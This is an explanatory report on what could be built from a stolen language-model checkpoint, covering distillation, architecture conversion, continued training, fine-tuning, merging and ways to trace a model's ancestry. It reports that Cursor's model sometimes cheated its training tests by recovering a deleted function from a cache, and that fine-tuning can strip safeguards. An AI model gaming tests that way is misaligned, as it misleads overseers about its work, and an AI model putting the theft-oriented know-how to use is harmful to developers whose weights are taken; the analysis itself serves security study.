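This is also approximate because two models with different tokenizers can have slightly different information about the same text. For example, if a tokenizer has an entry for "World", the tokens "Hello" and "Worl" show that the next letter is not "d", because the tokenizer would otherwise have used the longer entry. The method partly corrects for this by multiplying each probability by the chance that the next token starts with a space or another character that ends a word.

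A student that shares the teacher's tokenizer gets a score for every vocabulary entry at each position, but a student with a different tokenizer, scored on stretches of text, gets only one number per stretch. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) argues that one number cannot direct probability to a specific token. In its example, the student learns that "unlock" should have a probability of 0.40, but not whether the rest belongs to "unload" or "undo". *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) computes exact scores when the student's vocabulary is a subset of the teacher's, and offers a fast approximation for large vocabularies when it isn't.

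The easiest test is to give a model a new tokenizer and train it to match the original version. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 59.3 on seven benchmarks with its own tokenizer. With Qwen2's tokenizer, it averaged 58.6 after likelihood matching and 55.7 after ordinary training on text. Gemma 2 2B lost more, falling from 58.0 to 55.1 after likelihood matching and to 51.6 after ordinary training.

A harder test used a maths model with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and a general model with 2 billion as the student. The teacher averaged 74.6 per cent on two sets of maths problems. The student reached 51.7 per cent by training on worked solutions alone, and 53.3 per cent when likelihood matching was added. This 1.6-point gain from the teacher's probabilities is consistent with the small advantage full logits had over text when the tokenizers were the same. The tests covered models of up to 8 billion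 parameters and about 0.6 billion training tokens, and did not include on-policy distillation.

A thief can avoid the problem altogether by copying the teacher's tokenizer, but the student's vocabulary then points to its origin.

### When the architectures differ

Nearly all strong language models are transformers, in which the attention step compares each new token with every earlier one. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the new token's query by each earlier key, uses a softmax to turn the results into proportions, and averages the values weighted by those proportions. The keys and values for the whole text have to stay in memory, so long documents require a lot of memory.

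State-space models such as Mamba, and the related designs known as linear attention, keep a summary of fixed size instead. The connection with transformers appears if one leaves out the softmax. For a token with query q, the attention step then gives

Σ_i (q · k_i) v_i = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

where k_i and v_i are the keys and values of the tokens so far. The bracket on the right is a table whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The model can add one term to it for each token and then discard that token's key and value.

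In *The Mamba in the Llama*, Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) used this correspondence to build Mamba layers from a transformer's weights. They put the weights that produced queries, keys and values into the parts of Mamba with matching roles. This substitution alone doesn't work well because it omits the softmax, so they gave the new layers a larger summary and trained them to imitate the original model. The team kept a quarter of the attention layers and left the feed-forward layers unchanged, which they assumed hold most of the model's knowledge. After 20 billion tokens of training, the hybrid did about as well as the original on chat tests.

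*Transformers to SSMs* (Bick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOHAWK, a method that starts by training the student layer by layer. It first trains each new layer until its pattern of which tokens draw on which others resembles the teacher's attention pattern, then matches the layer's output to that of the teacher's layer. In both stages every layer receives the teacher's activations as input, so all the layers can train at once. Finally, the method copies the teacher's remaining weights and trains the whole student on the teacher's logits. Training on the logits alone gave much worse results. With 3 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what the best earlier Mamba models had used, the student beat all earlier Mamba models of similar size, though it stayed behind its teacher. A version that kept 4 of the 24 attention layers averaged 66.0 per cent, compared with the teacher's 67.2.

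This matters more to a thief than full logits do, because text cannot replace the teacher's activations and layers. Converting a model requires having its weights.

Conversion has since become very cheap. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) removed every attention layer from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using 350 to 700 million tokens for each. The largest conversion took about 68 hours on eight chips and cost less than $2,000. One converted 7-billion-parameter model kept 92 per cent of its teacher's margin over random guessing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and nearly all of it on several easier tests. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) describes distilling a separate student for each subject and then averaging the students' weights into one model, so that a developer can improve the model in one subject without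 retraining the other students.

### Which skills survive

Those good scores came from short tests. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) gave longer tests to several published conversions. They asked the models to find facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and they averaged eight maths scores. The table gives each student's result in per cent, with its teacher's in brackets. The last two rows are Raje and colleagues' own conversions.

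| Converted model | Teacher | Finding facts | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QRWKV6-7B, from Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 (100) | 10.6 (49.0) |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9 (99.8) | 21.6 (36.0) |
| HypeNet-5B | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 58.0 (99.9) | 6.4 (58.5) |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 100 (99.9) | 67.6 (81.1) |
| OPAL-MiMo | MiMo-7B-RL | 97.7 (97.0) | 72.2 (77.3) |

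Compounding errors are a particular problem for a model with a fixed-size summary, because each mistake changes the summary used for every later prediction. The earlier conversions had trained only on a fixed collection of texts. Raje and colleagues kept every fourth attention layer and followed the usual stages, then added on-policy distillation. The student began with answers of 512 tokens, and the training program doubled the length whenever progress stalled, up to 32,000. The conversion took about 3 billion tokens, 2 billion of them generated by the student.

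To test whether the on-policy stage was responsible, the researchers trained the same half-finished student in three ways, using 400 million tokens each time. It reached 33.3 per cent on AIME'24 after training on text it wrote itself, 17.5 per cent on text the teacher wrote and 17.1 per cent on existing text. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities in all three cases, so the difference came from who had written the text.

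The students fell furthest behind their teachers on hard problems. OPAL-Qwen3 scored 92.0 per cent on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems, against its teacher's 96.4, but 40.4 against 63.7 on the competition problems of AIME'25. The student with a new tokenizer kept 79 per cent of its teacher's score on grade-school problems and 60 per cent on harder ones. Part of the loss is in reliability, because OPAL-MiMo solved as many AIME'24 problems as its teacher (83.3 per cent) when given eight attempts at each, but was right less often on a single attempt.

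Conversion can also weaken long reasoning. When Goldstein and colleagues converted a Qwen3 reasoning model, longer answers improved its maths less than they improved the teacher's. The converted model also repeated itself in loops until they added reasoning text to the training data. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that conversion on pretraining-style text may weaken the instruction-following and alignment that came from post-training, and describes this as common to all existing methods of converting to hybrid designs.

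General knowledge survives better, but a converted model has an advantage there because it starts with its teacher's feed-forward layers. The results therefore don't show how much of that knowledge a smaller student could learn from random weights. The experiments measured retrieval, maths and short general tests, so they provide little evidence of how well a student would keep a frontier model's ability to work as an agent for hours.

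### How strong a teacher can a new student use?

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, worked out how a new student's loss depends on its teacher. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training data, and in others they did the reverse. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1. The following formula predicted their losses to within about 1 per cent:

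L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it learns from, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on that many tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

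Everything after the first L_T is the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text, so a student with unlimited size and training text would match its teacher. The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The square bracket accounts for whether the teacher or the student is the stronger learner. With limited size and training text, the formula always gives the student a somewhat higher loss than its teacher, although in a few of the experiments a student did better than its teacher.

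A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Beyond some point the second effect is larger, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had already proposed calculating the best teacher size from the student's size. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on each model's ability to learn, which is affected by its training data as well as its size. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a large one with the same loss. The best teacher for a larger student has a lower loss.

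If this holds for frontier models, a stolen teacher's only advantage over an open-weight one in this kind of training is its lower loss, and a very small student might not benefit from it. The advantage would go mainly to thieves who can afford to train a large student. However, the law covers pretraining on web text, and its teachers had only been pretrained. A thief may have only the post-trained checkpoint, whose probabilities for web pages could be a worse guide. Much of that checkpoint's value also lies in behaviour that loss on web text hardly measures.

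Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training of the same student. Given enough text or compute, ordinary training always produced a student as good as the distilled one, and with very large amounts it could produce a better one. Distillation reached that level faster, and larger students kept this advantage up to larger amounts of compute. When the comparison included the compute used to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was always better.

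### What changes when the teacher costs nothing to train

A thief does not pay for training the teacher, which was the item that made distillation a bad bargain. Using the rules of thumb from earlier, and writing N_T and D_T for the teacher's active parameters and training tokens, the full bill for one student is

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

Take a student with 30 billion active parameters that learns from 5 trillion tokens, with the invented 100-billion-parameter model as its teacher.

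| Item | FLOP | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 9 × 10²³ | The thief |
| Running the teacher over the same text | 1 × 10²⁴ | The thief |
| Training the teacher | 9 × 10²⁴ | The original developer |

The thief uses 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 17 per cent of the total. At half of an H100's peak speed, this takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, or 44 days on 1,000 chips.

More than half of the thief's compute goes to running the teacher. Without a teacher, the same 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would train the student on 10.6 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Distillation is therefore the better use of compute only if the student learns more from 5 trillion tokens with the teacher's probabilities than from 10.6 trillion without them. The student's size favors distillation, as does the difficulty of finding twice as much good text. But 5 trillion tokens is about ten times the most that Busbridge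 and colleagues tried, so their experiments can't show which method would work better here.

Distillation compares better with ordinary training if a second student reuses the teacher's scores. The Samsung team's method stores about 12 sampled tokens at each position, so the scores for 5 trillion tokens would fill 180 terabytes. A second student with the same tokenizer could reuse them to train on the same text. This would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP, no more than ordinary training on that text. Busbridge and colleagues treat this reuse as the best case for distillation.

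The thief also has to use a new student heavily before it saves compute overall. The student takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to produce a token, compared with the teacher's 2 × 10¹¹, so the savings make up for the 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to create it after about 14 trillion tokens. Reaching that volume is much harder for a small group than for a company with millions of customers.

Converting the invented model would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1/600 of the compute for the new student, if Raje and colleagues' recipe worked on it with the same 3 billion tokens. None of these studies converted a model that large. The converted model would have as many parameters as the original. At 128,000 tokens, though, Raje and colleagues' hybrids needed only about a quarter of the memory for past text and ran about twice as fast with many users at once.

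### What a student picks up by accident

A student model can acquire traits that nobody meant to teach it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, in which they told a teacher model to love something, such as cats, and then had it continue number sequences. The numbers did not mention the trait, yet some students fine-tuned on them began to name cats as their favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

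For a thief who uses their own design, such traits matter only if they reach a student that started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weaker effect across families. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and a Qwen student and a Llama student both trained on them. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once, but smaller experiments with two runs showed the same gap.

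*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) goes further and finds that transfer does not require the two models to share initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models, whereas most earlier ones used chat models. Researchers also disagree about the cause. The paper that recounts the original experiments attributes the effect, in its title, to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added tables of weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds the effect without LoRA.

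*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why the effect weakens between models. Adding a particular list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations can make it talk about cats. It also makes the model better at predicting text written by a cat-loving copy of itself, even if the text is about something else. Training on such text therefore pushes the student in the direction of that vector. Much of this direction is specific to one model, so text from a different model gives a weaker push.

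Number sequences are an extreme case. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises two studies in which ordinary prose carried traits between model families more readily, and most distillation data is closer to prose. A new student could therefore pick up some of the stolen model's preferences from its text. A converted student could inherit them more directly, since it starts with most of the stolen model's weights.

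### Recognising a distilled student

A developer who suspects that a rival's model learned from its own can look for traces of the teacher in the student's predictions. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) turned this into a statistical test. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the suspects were versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning for some of 500 questions, and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measured the probability each model gave to each token of the teacher's reasoning.

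A single question gave very little evidence because the two groups overlapped heavily, but the combined evidence from all 500 questions separated them completely. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. With 50 independent models for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning gave weaker signals, but the test still flagged them at the 5 per cent level.

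Chen and Du state three limits. The comparison models are expensive to train if the teacher is a frontier model, they must go through the same training procedure as the suspect, and the investigator must know some of the questions on which the suspect trained. The study also does not show whether the test can tell one teacher's students from another's, because its independent models learned from reference answers.

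The need for known questions is a particular problem after a theft, because the developer has no log of the requests made to the stolen copy. When a rival distils through an API, the provider has that log and can use the requests for the test. Watermarks don't help after a theft either. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to rewrite a teacher's reasoning so that it contained a hidden association between a trigger and a response. Students trained on the rewritten text learned the association, and a few questions were enough to detect it with essentially no false alarms. But like most defences against distillation, the rewriting is not part of the weights, so text from a stolen copy would not contain the mark.

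## What can be built by training a stolen checkpoint further?

A thief who is content with the stolen model's design doesn't need to train a separate student model. Anyone with suitable software can continue training the stolen checkpoint on new text, examples or tasks. Developers often do this with open-weight models, and their published results show what a thief could expect. The extra training usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. The harder part is finding data and tasks that teach the model something it doesn't already know.

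The table applies the earlier rules of thumb to the invented model, which has 100 billion active parameters and took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The amounts of training are only examples, and real runs vary widely.

| Form of training | Example | FLOP | Share of original training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continued pretraining | 500 billion tokens of text | 3 × 10²³ | 1/30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/150,000 |
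| Reinforcement learning | 50,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each, 20,000 tokens per attempt | 1.3 × 10²² | 1/700 |
| Pruning to half the size | 100 billion tokens, with the original as teacher | 5 × 10²² | 1/180 |

The first row is 6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) operations, which takes a week on 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. Reinforcement learning takes 8 × N operations per token, because the model has to generate each token (2 × N) before it can be trained on it (6 × N).

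### Continued pretraining and forgetting

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually raise it from near zero at the start of pretraining, which they call warming up, and then lower it gradually, often to a tenth of its peak. The updates are therefore small by the end of the run, when the checkpoint is finished. If the thief continues training at that low rate, the model may learn new material slowly. Raising the rate again, or re-warming, speeds up learning but disturbs what the model has already learned.

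*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied re-warming in a model with 410 million parameters. The group behind it ran larger experiments for *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024). They trained a model of similar size on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then on 200 billion tokens of German web pages. In some runs, they replaced part of the German text with text from the first stage, a technique called replay. The table shows the final losses.

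| Share of old text in the second stage | Loss on the old text | Loss on German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on all 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the German training, the model's loss on the old text was 2.17. Training on German without replaying any of the old text raised that loss by 1.39 nats, so the model gave the correct token about a quarter of the probability it had given before. Replaying 1 per cent prevented about half of that increase and had almost no effect on the German loss. With 25 per cent replay, the average of the two losses equalled that of a new model trained on both the old text and the German, and the training used 40 per cent as much compute.

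A smaller change in the training data did less harm. Ibrahim and colleagues took a 10-billion-parameter model trained on one large English dataset and trained it further on another, with 5 per cent of the data replayed from the first. Its average loss was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for a model trained from scratch with twice the compute. The model trained from scratch did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scoring 37.8 per cent against 28.8 per cent (guessing gives 25 per cent). The researchers suspected that the limited amount of training data caused this gap, and pointed to a later project that used their methods without a drop in MMLU performance.

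A thief would have to replay a substitute for the original training data, such as public web text. The substitute may protect less well against forgetting than the exact text that Ibrahim and colleagues replayed, especially for skills learned from licensed or specially written material.

In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) tried to improve a model's general abilities instead of teaching it a new language. They took a 15-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens and trained it on another 300 billion. Most of the text came from the original sources, but they added 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers. They measured the model's average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense, multilingual maths and coding.

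| Further training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 48.9 |
| 300 billion tokens of the original mixture | 51.5 |
| The same, with questions and answers mixed in throughout | 53.4 |
| The same, with questions and answers only in the last 50 billion tokens | 54.3 |
| Finished recipe, 100 billion tokens | 55.0 |
| Finished recipe, 300 billion tokens | 56.1 |
| Finished recipe, 1 trillion tokens | 56.8 |

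The first 100 billion tokens of the finished recipe raised the score by 6.1 points, and the next 900 billion added only 1.8. The team suspected that repeating the same documents was becoming less useful. Training on the documents most similar to the questions and answers during the last part of the trillion-token run raised the score to 57.9. A thief with good data could therefore get much of the benefit with well under the 3 × 10²³ FLOP in the example.

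The two groups disagree about re-warming the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues found it necessary for learning the new data well, while Parmar and colleagues found that any warm-up lowered their scores. Parmar's model had been trained on far more text, and its new data resembled the old. A thief would also start with a heavily trained model, but the new data might differ from the developer's, so neither result settles which learning rate to use.

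*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) proposes a way to calculate how much a checkpoint's earlier training is worth on new text. The method measures the checkpoint's loss on that text and estimates how much training compute would have produced it. For the model and text tested, the estimate was 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about a four-hundredth of the 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP that the rule of thumb gives for pretraining the model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens. The planned 55 billion tokens of further training added 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the estimate is right, a thief with a specialised purpose could gain much less from a stolen model than its original training compute suggests.

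Further training is commonly used to adapt a model to a region's languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes further training of Nvidia's open models of 30 and 120 billion parameters on material for Southeast Asia, emphasizing worked reasoning, code and translated text over ordinary web pages. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes training on a trillion tokens for a similar purpose, and reports that the gains appeared early and the model remained competitive on general tests. Both projects had permission to use their starting models, but a thief could apply the same methods to a stolen one.

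### Fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, on a much smaller set of examples. For instance, a company might train a general model on its own customer-service answers. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that the examples usually cost more than the training. It can also remove a model's safeguards.

A base model pretrained on more text can perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same examples. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on an instruction-following test than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. On several general tests, it did only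 as well as a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens.

To find out why, the researchers trained much smaller models on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. So did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower rate reduces the damage but also limits how much the model can learn from the new examples.

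The results do not show that a frontier checkpoint would have this problem. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, about 430 per parameter, and left open whether it would appear with more. OLMo-1B began to decline after about 2,500 tokens per parameter. The invented model was trained on 150 per active parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, which the experiments don't establish, a large stolen model would be less likely to have this problem than a small one trained on the same number of tokens.

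### Reinforcement learning

More reinforcement learning can improve a checkpoint that has already been through it, as commercial checkpoints usually have. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters on a set of maths problems, then on harder problems, each made by combining two of the originals. The second round raised the model's score on AIME'24 by 9.7 percentage points. The final model also scored 3 points higher on average than one trained on the combined problems from the start.

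How much a thief could improve a stolen checkpoint depends partly on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Some researchers argue that it mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. One sign of this would be that the model succeeds more often on a single attempt but solves no more problems when it has many attempts. If these researchers are right, the starting checkpoint limits the result, and a stolen frontier model would have a lasting advantage over a weaker open one. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI coding company Cursor, reports that both measures improved throughout the model's training. In that case, someone with a weaker model and enough good tasks could partly catch up.

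The tasks take a lot of work to set up, and a thief would have to build something similar to Cursor's system. Cursor ran its model in hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in a single cluster, each containing a full programming environment. It also kept a copy of its own product running so that the tools behaved as they would for customers.

### How far Cursor took an open checkpoint

Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, shows what a company with its own data can add to someone else's model. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Moonshot said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). This use was lawful, but the technical steps would be much the same with a stolen checkpoint.

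Cursor first continued pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. It spent most of the compute on texts of 32,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 256,000, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. To check whether the continued pretraining helped the reinforcement learning, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with the lowest loss before reinforcement learning then earned the highest rewards.

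The results below come from Cursor's own tests, with scores that the models' developers reported in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and which closely resembles the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 barely beat the score Moonshot had reported for the original model. The gain on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, is clear by either measure. Further training thus brought an open model close to a leading proprietary one on the work Cursor cared about, but there is less evidence that it improved the model elsewhere.

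Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and users discovered the connection. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Lee Robinson, a vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and the rest came from Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, but Robinson's quote refers to compute.

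By that account, Cursor used three times as much compute as had gone into its starting point. A thief who did the same with the invented model would need another 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the theft would have saved only a quarter of the total compute. The thirtieth in the earlier example therefore represents a light adaptation, and a serious attempt to improve a checkpoint can take more compute than the original training.

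Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint and says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For one kind, it had an agent delete a feature from working software, then trained the model to restore the feature, using the software's tests to score the result. The model sometimes cheated, for example by recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache. A thief could make such tasks from public code but would have to catch this kind of cheating.

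The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85 per cent of the model's compute went into Cursor's training and the rest into the base model. It also reports that the model matched those two rivals on two coding tests, one of them Cursor's own. Cursor had thus improved on the same starting weights twice within a few months.

However, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor is training its next model from scratch, at a size comparable to the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic and with 10 to 20 times the compute of its earlier models. The Composer 2 report had noted that the model was probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability. A developer with enough compute and experience may gain more from choosing a new design than from keeping an inherited one.

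### Making the model smaller or larger

A thief can prune a model by removing parts of it, such as whole layers or the least-used experts, and then training the rest to recover the lost ability. The intact original can act as the teacher during this training. If a thief halved the invented model to 50 billion active parameters and trained it on 100 billion tokens, the training would take 3 × 10²² FLOP and running the teacher another 2 × 10²². The new 30-billion-parameter student in the previous section took about 40 times as much compute. The pruned model keeps the original tokenizer and layer design, which saves effort but makes its origin easier to recognise. How much ability it loses depends on what the thief removes, and 100 billion tokens may not be enough to restore it.

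A developer can also enlarge a model by adding parameters. One method, often called upcycling, turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. The developer makes the experts by copying each feed-forward block several times, then adds a small router that chooses among them. The experts are identical at first, so the model gives the same answers as before. Further training makes the experts differ. If the router chooses one expert for each token, the number of active parameters barely changes, while the total can become several times larger. Another method adds new layers. Ibrahim and colleagues describe LLaMA Pro, which trains only the added weights to preserve what the model has already learned.

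Cursor made a small addition of this kind to Kimi. It added randomly initialized layers that predict several tokens ahead, which speeds up generation. It trained them to match the main model's logits, so this was distillation from the main model into the new layers.

These methods let a thief resize a stolen model without starting from scratch, but enlarging it adds knowledge only once the added weights have been trained further.

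### Merging with related models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models without training. Suppose a thief fine-tunes a stolen checkpoint S once on code, giving A, and separately on legal documents, giving B. A simple merge is

S + a(A − S) + b(B − S)

where a and b set how much of each change to keep. If a particular weight is 0.50 in S, 0.54 in A and 0.48 in B, then keeping both changes in full gives 0.52. Setting a and b to one half gives 0.51, the plain average of A and B. The arithmetic costs almost nothing, though the thief has to test the result because the two changes can interfere with each other.

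Merging works best for models that share an ancestor. Two models that start from different random weights may learn the same skill but store it in different places, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated numbers. Developers often merge checkpoints from the same run. The Phoenix-VL team, for example, tried different merges of its last few checkpoints and kept one of those merges instead of the final checkpoint.

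The need for related models to merge with limits anyone who steals an unpublished model. Open-weight models usually have many public variants, but an unpublished model has none until the thief makes them or the weights spread. The image model that leaked from the company NovelAI in 2022 did spread, and hobbyists merged it into their own models. A leak can therefore affect model building more than a theft by one group, because each recipient can reuse what the others have added.

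### What makes a stolen copy a worse starting point

For continued pretraining, a base model is a better starting point than the post-trained checkpoint that a thief is most likely to get. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text can erase the effects of post-training, as training on German text damaged the English of Ibrahim's model. The thief would then have to repeat the post-training without the original examples and tasks. One remedy is to keep an untouched copy and use it as a teacher afterwards, through the on-policy distillation described earlier. But for a small amount of fine-tuning or further reinforcement learning, the post-trained checkpoint may be better because it already has skills that the base model lacks. A later section covers whether the base model's weights can be recovered from the post-trained ones.

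Even a base model may be inconvenient to train further if its learning rate has already fallen for the last time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that raising the rate again, known as re-warming, temporarily increased the loss even when the text was the same as before. They suggest keeping a checkpoint from before the final drop and continuing from that. DeepSeek did this when it trained its V2 model on another 6 trillion tokens, with 30 per cent replay. Such checkpoints aren't used to serve customers, so they are less likely to be on the same machines as the finished weights.

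A copy made for serving customers usually lacks the optimizer state. In AdamW, a common optimizer, this state consists of running averages of each weight's recent gradients and their squares, which are used to set the size of the next update. Losing it matters very little. Parmar and colleagues found a negligible difference in accuracy between loading the old state and starting with a blank one. In Ibrahim's experiments, a blank state caused a sharp rise in training loss at first, but models with a steady learning rate recovered immediately.

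Compression causes more trouble, because developers often serve models with rounded weights, and a training update can be smaller than the gap between two permitted values. The usual workaround is to convert the weights to a finer format before training, or to leave them fixed and train small added matrices, as LoRA does. Neither method restores the detail lost to rounding, but the copy remains useful. In 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral leaked under the name miqu, and others fine-tuned it.

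Memory can be the main obstacle for a small group, even when the FLOP count is low. Training commonly takes 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. This applies to all of a model's experts, including inactive ones. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 would need about 17 terabytes, not counting activations, which would fill more than 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. LoRA needs much less because it keeps gradients and averages only for the weights it adds.

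Training the inherited architecture also requires suitable software, and fast software is often specific to one make of chip. Cursor wrote its own routines for Kimi's experts, only for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Small numerical choices mattered, and one faster but less exact form of division made reinforcement learning collapse after about a hundred steps. Cursor also had to make the training program use the same experts that the model had used when generating text, because rounding differences could otherwise lead it to choose others. A competent team can solve such problems, but a thief with different chips and no access to the original software would have to solve more of them.

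### Recognising a descendant from its weights

Further training leaves much of the original model in place, so a model's weights can reveal its ancestry. If the suspect model has the same architecture as the original, an investigator can compare the two weight by weight. Models that started from different random weights are unlikely to match closely. Pruning, expanding or rearranging the model makes direct comparison harder, so researchers also look for broader patterns. For example, they can measure how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and check whether that variation rises and falls in the same pattern across the layers of both models.

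A dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how hard it is to interpret such a match. Huawei published the model on 30 June 2025, and four days later an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper alleging that it derived from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reports that the paper found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention patterns, where 1 is a perfect match. Pangu has 72 billion parameters and Qwen has 14 billion, so Huawei would have had to expand the model as well as retrain it. AI Apps therefore describes the alleged process as upcycling.

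The paper also cited a Qwen team copyright notice in the code Huawei released. The notice is evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but code is separate from weights, and open licences often allow such reuse.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), it said Pangu was not based on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had its own design innovations. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. The Decoder reports that the lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. HonestAGI's paper later disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survives.

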